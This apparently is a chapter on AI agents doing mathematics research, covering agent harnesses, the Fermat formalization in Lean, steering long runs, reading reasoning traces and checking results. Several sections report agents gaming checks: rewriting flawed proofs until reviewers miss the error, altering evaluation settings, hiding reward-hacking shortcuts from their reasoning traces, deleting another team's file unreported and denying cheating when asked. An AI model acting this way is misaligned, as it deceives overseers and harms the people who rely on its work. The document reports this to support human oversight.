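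The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, stating that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all those bizarre identities. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Ramanujan came up with his own identities, while the model worked on questions that mathematicians had posed. In that sense they had asked for the work, since people publish open problems in the hope that someone will solve them. But they had not asked for hundreds of answers in one day, which the association also objected to.

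People have to keep adding to lists of this kind. Chandra and colleagues had little success using agents to come up with new physics problems, and a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory found that people still formulate the questions. The mathematician Pavel Etingof and his co-author Slava Gerovitch, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), expect AI to help here too, "by enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". Bui-Thanh's question came from ordinary reading while he was preparing a book chapter. He came across a proof about the trapezoidal rule, simple enough for calculus students, and wondered what would happen if he used its central step more than once.

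## Building the harness

A brief sets out what an agent should work on. Over a run of several hours or days, the agent will forget things, make mistakes and get stuck, and the harness determines how these problems are handled. The people who build the harness decide what the agent keeps on file, which other agents check its work, when it has to stop and when it asks a person.

### What the parts do

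Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem that follows from three lemmas, A, B and C, and the proof of C uses A.

The agents need a memory because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. In a long run, the software has to shorten or clear older text, and the agent loses whatever it didn't write to a file. Schwartz's task summaries protected against this. Zimmer and colleagues have their agents keep a report on every experiment, including the failures, and a to-do list of open questions and unverified claims. After a reset, the agent reads both before it continues. In this case, it would find that A is finished and why its last attempt at B failed.

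Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, describe a harness that also keeps a memory across sessions, mainly of mistakes. They argue that a correct derivation rarely helps with a different problem, but a model that confuses two similar notations will probably do it again. The harness turns such mistakes into a list of things to avoid.

Their harness divides the work into a graph of tasks. A coordinating agent can start tasks A and B at the same time but holds back task C, which depends on A, until A is done. If B's result turns out to be false, only the work that depends on B has to change. A ledger lists each task with its owner and status, and only the coordinator can edit it, so other agents can't record progress they haven't made. Each agent writes in its own folder, and its results reach the others only after a check. Without the check, an error in A could end up in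 C before anyone noticed.

The harness also needs a rule for stopping, because an agent that can't prove a claim may keep revising the same bad argument. When Cao's agents get stuck, they write a note on what they have proved and where they are blocked. A mathematician can annotate the note or give an instruction, and the agents resume from there. In two months, the builders and their collaborators solved 11 problems with the system.

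*MathCoPilot* involves the mathematician earlier. One agent proposes several proof strategies, and the mathematician picks or edits one before any proving starts. The proof then appears as a flowchart. If a step is too hard, the mathematician can click on it and have the agents break it into smaller ones.

### Aletheia's loop

Most harnesses for mathematics have separate agents for producing and judging. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, from early 2026, consists of little else. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe three subagents that work in a loop:

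1. The *generator* writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose.
2. The *verifier* looks for errors. If it approves the solution, Aletheia returns it.
3. If not, the *reviser* tries to repair the solution, and the verifier examines the new version.
4. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. At the limit, Aletheia reports that it has failed.

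All three subagents use a Gemini model, so it isn't obvious why the verifier would catch errors that the generator missed. Feng and colleagues noticed that a model can often recognize flaws in a solution once it is given the finished text without the reasoning trace, and they offer two possible explanations.

One explanation is that training rewards guessing and bluffing. A confident answer sometimes earns credit even when the model has no good argument for it, whereas admitting failure earns nothing. A verifier's task is to find faults, so bluffing helps it less.

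The other is that the trace misleads the model. A model chooses each token based on the text before it, so many pages of argument for a wrong solution make that solution more probable. For example, a trace might assume early on that a sequence always increases, then repeat this twenty times. By the end, the claim looks established. The verifier is given only the finished proof, which contains no support for the claim.

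Both explanations could be right. One could test the second by also showing the verifier the trace and checking whether it misses more errors.

The separation works, whatever the reason. On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aletheia scored 93 percent without tools. It beat Deep Think, Google's own reasoning system, on the same base model at every amount of computing tested. Some of those amounts were larger than Aletheia used, so more computing alone doesn't explain the gain.

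Aletheia also gave up when it had no good answer. It returned solutions to 29 of the 30 olympiad problems and scored 96 percent on those. It answered fewer than 60 percent of a set of doctoral-level exercises, but more than 82 percent of those answers were right. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more reliable, because experts have little time to check them.

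Aletheia also needed tools for research, which included a trial on Erdős's open problems. A model without a search tool, when given a question about a knot, based its proof on a paper that doesn't exist. Internet access alone didn't solve this, so the team had to train the model to use search. After that it seldom invented papers, but it could still misquote them. One answer cited a real 1976 paper for a result the paper doesn't contain. Letting the model run Python reduced calculation errors only a little, probably because it already calculated well.

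### The AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, is designed for a mathematician who stays involved throughout. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with a version of the moving sofa problem, which asks how large a flat shape can be and still get around both left and right corners in a corridor.

The mathematician uploads a paper and talks to a *project coordinator*, an agent that asks which version of the problem they mean and what kind of result they want. The agent then drafts a research question and goals, and research starts only after the mathematician approves them. Each goal gets its own *workstream*, with a coordinator that can start more agents. In the sofa example, one workstream searches the literature while another writes code for a large computer search. A third runs the search once the code is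 ready.

The software enforces some of the rules, so an agent can't ignore them. A coding agent can't mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts it. If the search is too slow, the reviewer keeps rejecting the code, and the project coordinator eventually asks the mathematician for a better way to rule out cases. The mathematician can also step in at any time.

Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, tried the system on an open question about finite groups. One of its workstreams was looking for a counterexample, but a reviewer agent noticed a method that might prove the statement, so the workstream switched to trying to prove it. A reviewer then found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft, thought its strategy was "really, really clever" and realized he knew how to fill the gap. He would not have seen that strategy if the harness had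 discarded failed attempts.

Reviewer agents also cause problems. An agent that can't repair an argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewers no longer notice the error, which makes it harder for people to find too. In other cases the agents never agree and the argument gets worse with each revision, which Zheng and colleagues call a "death spiral". To end it, a workstream can refer the dispute to the project coordinator, and the user then gets a warning that the report may contain unresolved issues.

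Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems are meant as short research projects. The developers didn't see the problems, and the system couldn't ask anyone for help. It solved 23 of the 48 problems (48 percent), a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, had scored 19 percent.

That comparison is less controlled than Aletheia's. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, while Epoch AI's standard harness limits tokens. One of the co-mathematician's agents could also call on Deep Think, which is stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The 29-percentage-point difference therefore includes the effects of extra compute and a stronger prover.

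### Rules written for agents

A harness can also consist mostly of written instructions. Zimmer and colleagues give their agents ten general rules, plus a few for particular fields. Each general rule addresses a way in which agents go wrong:

| Rule | What agents tended to do without it |
|---|---|
| Never change how the results are evaluated | One agent changed the number of test samples to save time, which happened to make its method look better |
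| Finish all work that needs no input before reporting | They stopped to ask whether to continue, despite a long to-do list |
| Get a method working before moving on | One ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale", when the cause was one unnecessary matrix |
| Change one thing per experiment | They added a new idea to a successful change, so nobody could tell which had helped |
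| Work out the largest possible improvement first | They reported a small gain as a success without knowing how much was achievable |

Zimmer and colleagues recommend spelling out everything that matters, because agents reliably fail to do what the instructions only imply. They also recommend rules that someone can check, such as "change exactly one variable per experiment" rather than "be rigorous."

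The rule about changing one thing at a time helped in the twenty-hour run described at the start. The agent was trying to improve the method that adjusts a language model during training. A new normalization step improved the results by about 3 percent, and weight decay, a standard technique that the original code lacked, improved them by about 2 percent. Together they gave about 5 percent. If the agent had added both at once, it might have credited its new normalization step with the whole gain.

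The rule about finishing the work replaces a person who types "keep going". But an agent can disregard a written rule, so Zimmer's framework also allows automatic checks, such as a program that runs the tests whenever the agent edits a file.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, a team at Anthropic used a harness on a much larger job, aiming to have Claude write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, which relied on joint work with Richard Taylor. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was already formalizing the theorem, with £1 million in funding over five years. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, explains that he had promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s.

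Several early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, notes that they also duplicated work. The team succeeded after it switched to the lab's platform, also called Prove2Me. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, also leads the group that designed the platform, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much it helped.

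*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof. An agent may submit a proof that relies on other statements, even unproved ones. Lean checks that the theorem follows from those statements, and each unproved statement becomes a task open to any agent. Once agents have proved them all, the platform automatically marks the original theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform, so edits can't invalidate the proofs that rely on it.

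The result is a shared graph with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top. The argument below it starts by supposing that a solution exists for some prime exponent and constructing a curve from it, called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a *modular form*, a highly symmetric kind of function. Theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then show that there would have to be a modular form of a type that doesn't exist, so there can't be a solution. An agent working on Ribet's theorem could use the statement of Mazur's without reading its proof, or even before a proof existed.

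Dozens of agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for results to reuse. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Their time estimates were far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to finish a step that the agents had expected to take weeks, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

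Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement, but agents can waste days looking for such a proof. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before the proving agents started on it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent caught it by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

That evening, an agent found a mistake in one of its own reviews, which it had rechecked only because another agent objected. It had assumed that if *r* times *a* equals *r* times *b*, then *a* must equal *b*. This is true of ordinary numbers when *r* isn't zero, but it can fail for the objects in the lemma, as it does for hours on a clock face, where doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6.

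At about 10 p.m. on 17 August, the eleventh day, the platform accepted the last open statement and within the same minute marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The final proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's agents had written about six billion tokens. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was formalized, an agent described it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

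The agent was right to be careful, because the platform checks each proof only against the statements it relies on. The team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project, which would have failed if any proof had been missing. Two independent checking programs accepted the result, and Buzzard compiled and checked the code himself.

During the run, people made short comments on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The only statement they wrote was the one-line goal, and it was the only one they had to get right. It used only standard definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, so a mistake in any other statement could delay the proof but not change the meaning of the final theorem. Other projects on Prove2Me often need new definitions, and a person must then confirm each one, along with the goal and the main intermediate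 results. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original text translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, which they can compare with the original.

The agents also depended on earlier human work. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of the proof, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier partial formalization. Buzzard notes that the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but the earlier formalization covers the smaller ones.

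Because the design had the agents prove each theorem in isolation, they kept writing the same auxiliary results. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. An update to Lean and Mathlib later forced changes to about a quarter of the proof files.

### Engineering or research

Much of this work is software engineering. A programmer who knows no number theory could build a task ledger or make Lean compile faster. Contributors have used Prove2Me for a textbook on linear optimization and a theorem in complexity theory, which have little to do with Fermat. Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about mathematics from the Fermat formalization, although it shows what automatic formalization can now do.

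Zimmer's rules are harder to classify. Changing one thing at a time is a principle of research, and finding out which rules agents need is a small empirical study. But that study is about how agents behave, and its results apply equally to number theory and machine learning.

Building a harness is closest to research on the problem itself when the builder has to understand the problem. On Prove2Me, the person in charge of a project normally chooses the intermediate results that structure the proof, which requires knowing how the proof works. Chen and colleagues count this choice among the tasks that still need human judgement. In the Fermat run, however, the agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, so the human work on that harness was mainly engineering.

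### What stronger models replace

Some parts of a harness become unnecessary as models improve. Feng and colleagues report that the January 2026 version of Deep Think reached the same score on olympiad problems as the July 2025 version with about a hundredth of the compute. By October, OpenAI could get most of its published results from a single prompt to a single agent. The rule against stopping to ask whether to continue will also become unnecessary once models no longer stop to ask.

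Formalization has become much cheaper too. In one project, 30,000 agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 130,000 lines of Lean for a combinatorics textbook, for about $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents using newer models wrote 151,000 lines for another textbook, using two subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. The costs aren't directly comparable, because the larger project paid for each use and the smaller one paid flat fees. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the newer models from that of the harness.

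Comparisons that keep the model the same show that the harness still matters. Aletheia beat Deep Think on the same base model. In a test of three models on 21 undergraduate-level problems, *MathCoPilot* roughly doubled the success rate by having the models write a proof in ordinary language before turning it into Lean. Liu's number theory example suggests that the harness also matters for GPT-6 Astra, a much more recent model.

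Stronger models will probably need fewer rules about basic mistakes, but people will also give them larger jobs. The Fermat run used a model roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic still credits the shared graph with keeping the agents coordinated. The project is so large that a graph of its 29,511 theorems is useful however good the model is at proving each one.

Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of changing only the harness while keeping the model fixed, which they leave to future work. Such a test needn't be expensive. Their smallest listed project, the linear optimization textbook, took four agents one week on a single $200 subscription, so someone could repeat it with the same model but without the shared graph.

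## Steering a long run and reading its reasoning

A harness only handles the problems its builders thought of, so during a run someone may still have to choose between two approaches, point out an error, end the work or tell the agents to carry on.

### Six kinds of intervention

One way to sort these interventions is by what they supply:

| Kind | Example | What the sender has to know |
|---|---|---|
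| Encouragement | "Keep going" | Nothing about the work |
| Reminder of procedure | "Update the log before the next test" | The rule, and whether the agent is following it |
| Choice between branches | "Drop the computer search and work on the proof" | What the options are |
| Correction | "Those numbers no longer add up to zero" | What is true |
| New idea | "Try this theorem from another field" | The subject, or a neighbouring one |
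| Decision to stop | "End the search here" | Whether more time would help |

Encouragement and many reminders are passive prompting. Stopping a run is sometimes passive too. Anyone can set a twelve-hour limit in advance, but ending a run because its approach has failed takes judgement.

In *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with a system of agents called AIM on a problem about elastic material that contains a regular pattern of tiny inclusions. They wanted a simpler equation for the material as a whole and a limit on the error in its solution. AIM couldn't solve the whole problem, so the researchers split it into six parts and did two of them by hand.

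In the hardest part, AIM produced a convincing proof that relied on a property it hadn't justified. An expert spotted the gap and asked AIM to prove the property, but AIM failed. The expert then named and defined three mathematical tools, without explaining how to use them or knowing whether any would apply. AIM proved the property with one of them, Schauder theory. The finished proof shows that making the pattern four times finer halves the upper bound on the error. Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one might have thought of Schauder theory by itself.

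### Encouragement: the run on zeta zeros

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line. In the summer of 2026 it was still open, but mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie there. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. In the second session, one Claude agent coordinated about 60 subagents, and together they raised the proven share to 67.2 percent. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

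Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". But a longer account from Anthropic, which Claude compiled from the logs, shows that a few of his messages did more than encourage.

Sumner began the second session by telling Claude to resume its work and trust its abilities. The coordinator went through 106 ideas left over from the first session, found no partial proof among them, and replied that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". Sumner pressed it to attack the problem anyway. Within half an hour it had started thirteen lines of attack, three of which grew out of his suggestions. Those three led nowhere, and nothing else in that first wave came close to a proof. When he asked what would bring one closer, the coordinator listed six steps, from a modest checking tool up to the hypothesis itself. Rather than pick one, he wrote, "Let's do all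 rungs now."

About 21 hours in, when the run had produced almost nothing but failures, he asked for "more ideas and directions". Anyone could have sent that message, but it came at a good moment. Twelve hours earlier, a subagent had found an obstacle to one approach, and the coordinator had done nothing with it since. After the message, the coordinator proposed using the obstacle to limit the number of zeros off the line. The subagent assigned to this found that the plan couldn't work, reversed it, and got a lower bound on the number of zeros on the line.

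In the counting step, Claude's argument attaches a mathematical object to the zeros. A calculation with prime numbers guarantees that this object has at least 75 "positive directions" for every 100 zeros. Each zero on the line supplies at most one. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair supplies only one. If *x* of the 100 zeros are on the line, there can be at most *x* + (100 − *x*)/2 positive directions, so *x* must be at least 50 for the total to reach 75.

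Sumner then asked the coordinator to guess his next request. It guessed that he would want two thirds of the zeros, then all of them, then the Riemann hypothesis. It considered two thirds a well-posed goal and all the zeros impossible by this method. Three minutes later he wrote, "Push it to 2/3." The request was steering because he couldn't have written it before seeing the output, although it took no mathematics.

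The coordinator asked one subagent to raise the figure of 75, which improved the result only to 50.66 percent. It asked a second to find a way to make the pairs off the line count for less, and recommended a method. The second subagent read its files, produced nothing for 91 minutes, and spent about an hour on numerical experiments. It then found a short inequality by a method other than the recommended one. Four minutes after it saved the five-line proof to a file, a technical fault ended the run mid-sentence. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof line by line and restarted the subagent, which reached two thirds after eleven more minutes. The first subagent's improvement raised this to 67.2 percent. Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, has since confirmed the result by a more intuitive route and gone further, according to Live Science's *'This is what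 happened with Claude and me'*.

Anthropic suggests that "keep going" may have helped because Claude had learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are, and encouragement got it past some of this scepticism. That may be so, but nobody repeated the session without the encouragement. A simpler explanation is that each message led to more attempts. Thirty of the 60 subagents attacked the hypothesis without success, while two supplied the core ideas, so giving up after the first bad day would have meant missing the good idea. In that case, encouragement would have worked even if it did nothing for Claude's confidence, and the messages could have been automated.

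The paper Anthropic released, with Claude as its author, states that Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation". This is a generous description of his messages, but his refusal to let the work stop did affect the outcome.

### Reminders: "Claude's Cycles"

Knuth (2026), in *Claude’s Cycles*, describes a much shorter run on a problem from his work on *The Art of Computer Programming*. The problem concerns a cube of *m* × *m* × *m* points in which each side wraps around to the opposite side. Each point has three possible steps, one forward along each axis. The task is to divide the steps among three round trips, so that each trip visits every point exactly once. For *m* = 3, each trip has 27 steps. Knuth had solved this case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by experiment for every size from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

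In February 2026, Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's exact words. He also told it to record the result of every test program in a file called plan.md before doing anything else. Claude kept skipping this step, so he had to remind it after every two or three programs. It also stopped a few times on random errors, and he lost some earlier search results when he restarted it.

The reminders contained no mathematics, but the records may well have mattered. In its 15th exploration, Claude noticed that every step raises the sum of the three coordinates by one, so the points form layers and each step leads to the next layer. In the 20th exploration, a random search found a solution for one small cube. Claude couldn't generalize it, concluded that it needed "pure math", and spent several more explorations on an idea that almost worked.

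In exploration 30, the model went back to the solution from exploration 20 and found that the choice of direction within each layer depended on only one coordinate. In exploration 31, about an hour into the session, it used this observation to write a program that worked for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested the program on every odd *m* up to 101, and Knuth wrote a proof.

Stappers then asked Claude to continue with the even sizes. It got stuck, and by the end it couldn't write and run its test programs properly, so he stopped the search. The website Engineer's Codex says this second attempt took about four hours. It also reports that Ho Boon Suan later used an OpenAI model to generate a program that handles even sizes from 8 to beyond 200, and that another OpenAI model wrote a 14-page proof that the program is correct. So AI could solve the even case, but Stappers lost little by ending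 a session in which the agent could no longer test its ideas properly.

### Ideas: how the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found

Alpöge gave Claude far more to work with. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes combining two very different ideas in a *toy setting*, a simplified problem that makes it easier to see how ideas work. One idea was already new and, to him, shocking. He then guided the work to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting", and from there Claude began to outpace him.

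The letter includes a rough timeline that Claude put together for him. It begins on 6 October with an argument from OpenAI's release that day. Alpöge recognized the argument as a version of a method by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, with one important ingredient missing.

Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To limit how many points of some kind there are, one constructs a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 points, or at most ten if every point is a tenfold zero. The missing part was an equivalent of this *multiplicity* for whole numbers. A polynomial has a multiple zero where its derivative is zero too, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so an equivalent is hard to find.

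Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute, and on 20 October they settled on a sum over prime powers. Ideas from the toy setting led them to chains of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain imitates some multiplicity. Once they had a multiplicity of two, Alpöge was sure that longer chains would give them the rest. Claude suggested using about √*X* links for a sum that runs up to *X*, which means about a thousand links for a sum up to one million. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such moments, and he chose this one as the example that would amaze other mathematicians. The timeline ends on 16 November, 41 days after it began, with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Computer checks by Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) and others have confirmed the proof.

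Alpöge says he supplied ideas and chose where to apply them. He had wanted to work on this problem since his student days and had tried to learn every tool that might help, which is probably why he saw Stepanov's method in OpenAI's result so quickly. Towards the end he was, as he puts it, out of his element, because he knew little about the kind of symmetric functions involved. He warns that he is partly paraphrasing Claude's summaries of the parts he understands least. The letter is therefore a better source for what he contributed than for how Claude's contributions work.

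The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, writing in *Quanta*, contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing (Persiflage, 2026, *Initial Thoughts on RH*).

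### What a director can read during a run

Nobody can read everything a long run produces. The output of the two zeta sessions would take about 39 working weeks to read, at three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, and the Fermat run produced almost 200 times as much. A director therefore has to choose between reading full reasoning traces, agents' summaries, logs and, in some projects, a graph of how the results depend on each other.

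Summaries are the quickest to read, but relying on them led to mistakes in the zeta run. The coordinator usually read only each subagent's final message and rarely looked at its files. When one referee agent proposed a repair to the proof, the coordinator credited it to another referee, which had only worked out the details. The wrong credit ended up in the draft paper, and Claude found it later when it went through the complete logs.

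A log also records the failures that a summary tends to leave out. Knuth could recount Stappers's run exploration by exploration, presumably thanks to the log in plan.md. But a log is useful only if the agent keeps it up to date, and Stappers had to keep reminding Claude to do so.

A dependency graph like the one in the Fermat run gives an overview of progress, but it can be misleading. On the seventh day of that run, the number of proved theorems in the graph fell, though no work had been lost. The agents had rearranged the proof, and some finished theorems were no longer part of it.

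### What traces reveal

A director has to read an agent's reasoning trace to find out why the agent believes something. Anthropic published excerpts from the Fermat run without verifying the mathematics in them. Claude chose most of the excerpts.

On the eighth day, an agent needed to know how many supersingular curves, a special type of curve, there are for the prime 11. It wrote that there was one. Then it remembered a formula that assigns each curve a whole number based on its symmetry. Dividing 1 by each of these numbers and adding the results should give 5/12. One curve can't be enough, because 5/12 isn't 1 divided by a whole number. The agent noticed the conflict, wavered, and decided to "just trust" another agent's answer of two. It then recalled what the two curves were and marked the answer with a tick.

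The answer is right, since the two symmetry numbers are 4 and 6, and 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. But the agent never did this sum in the excerpt, even though it had the formula. It relied on its memory and on another agent instead. Someone who saw only the answer and the tick would have assumed that the agent had checked it properly.

A trace can also reveal a problem with the plan. On the fourth day, an agent looked at a lemma that another agent had expected to take a few days. It realized that the suggested proof relied on Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. It found a shortcut for the Frey curve, the only curve that mattered for Fermat's Last Theorem, but not for the more general curves in the lemma. A director who read this would see that the schedule was too optimistic, and could ask whether a narrower lemma would be enough.

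### Where traces mislead

A reasoning trace can leave out things that affected the result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut is a way of getting credit without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognizes a test and prints the expected answer. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

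The penalty had made the reasoning look better without making it a better guide to the model's behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A director's messages don't retrain the model, so complaining about a shortcut during a run shouldn't have the same lasting effect. But even at the lower figure, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned, which is a problem for anyone who relies on traces. A director has good reason to investigate when a trace mentions a shortcut, but still has to look at the files the agent changed and the commands it ran when the trace mentions none.

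Even complete logs may not show where an idea came from. The coordinator of the zeta run drew on a mathematical theory when it proposed using the obstacle as a tool. Almost nothing it had read in the session mentioned that theory, but at the start it had read several one-line notes that described the problem in similar terms. Claude later studied the logs and couldn't tell whether those notes had prompted the idea.

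### When to step in

These runs suggest several signs that an agent needs help:

- It can no longer do things it did earlier, as when Claude stopped being able to run its own test programs. A fresh start from the log may help, but more encouragement probably won't.
- It has stopped keeping records. This is easy to ignore while the work is going well, and expensive after the next crash.
- Different approaches keep failing for the same reason. In the zeta run, the early attempts kept arriving at the same unproved statement or an equivalent of it, so another attempt of the same kind had little chance.
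- An argument relies on a claim that nobody has proved, as AIM's did.
- A result is much better than anyone expected. When a subagent reported that half the zeros were on the line, the coordinator told Sumner that "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent three referees to attack different parts of the argument.

An agent's silence is a much weaker reason to step in. If Sumner or the coordinator had stopped every agent that produced nothing for an hour, they would have stopped the one that later found the key inequality. A false statement in the middle of a trace may not be a reason to step in either. A director who corrected the agent as soon as it wrote that there was one supersingular curve would have interrupted it just before it noticed the error on its own.

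Intervening too often also loses work. Two minutes after the zeta run's first subagents started, Sumner interrupted it, which cancelled two of them, and they never ran. Each of Stappers's restarts was necessary, but he lost results to them too.

The director may also be wrong. The zeta coordinator knew far more mathematics than Sumner, yet its advice on method was wrong at both decisive steps. For two thirds, it recommended a method that another subagent later showed could not work without further assumptions. The subagents reached the result because they were free to ignore the advice. If the coordinator had checked on them every ten minutes and sent them back to the plan, it might have prevented both discoveries.

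A suggestion is therefore often safer than an order. When the coordinator restarted the crashed subagent, it sent a checklist of seven items, and the subagent dropped one because it had found a one-line workaround. The expert who worked with AIM offered three tools and let the system find out which one worked. Directors who aren't sure of their advice can likewise offer several options and let the agent test them. They can also explain their reasons, so that the agent can tell when the advice no longer applies.

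## Checking the result

An agent usually ends a run by reporting that the task is done. The report is often true, but it is poor evidence because agents sometimes cheat or guess without saying so.

### Cheating and guessing

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent cheats by passing the check on a task without doing the task properly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the other rates, including 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file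 that another team was still using and did not report it.

The figures are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the best models could easily change if the test were repeated. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to reverse that way. Even the lowest rate is one run in 125, and Schwartz's project had 102 tasks.

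Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Forbidding cheating helps more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on security puzzles, where cheating mostly meant looking up the answer. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning.

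Guessing is a separate problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the firm put this rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If the model got 80 questions out of 100 right, it would give wrong answers to about 12 of the others and admit ignorance on about 8. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests but guessed more than any of these three, so a director can't avoid checking by picking a trustworthy model.

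### Six checks, from cheap to expensive

The table runs roughly from the cheapest and weakest check to the most expensive and strongest.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model again | Slips in algebra, skipped steps | A mistaken idea that the model keeps using | The model changes its answer |
| Asking a different model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that both models make | The models disagree |
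| Numerical tests and special cases | Wrong factors and signs, false general claims | Rare exceptions, bad arguments for true results | A number doesn't match |
| Independent re-derivation | Faults in the method | A misreading that both derivations share | The two answers differ |
| Expert reading | False assumptions, misused theorems, pointless results | Slips in long calculations | Nobody can justify a step the expert asks about |
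| Formal proof | Gaps in the logic | A formal statement that means something else | The proof doesn't compile |

Asking again works best in a new session without the agent's old notes. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes an agent that wrote its misunderstandings into code comments and later treated them as true. These mistakes were rare but took so long to undo that the project probably went more slowly than it would have by hand. Models have improved a great deal since, but any agent that works from its own notes can make the same mistake.

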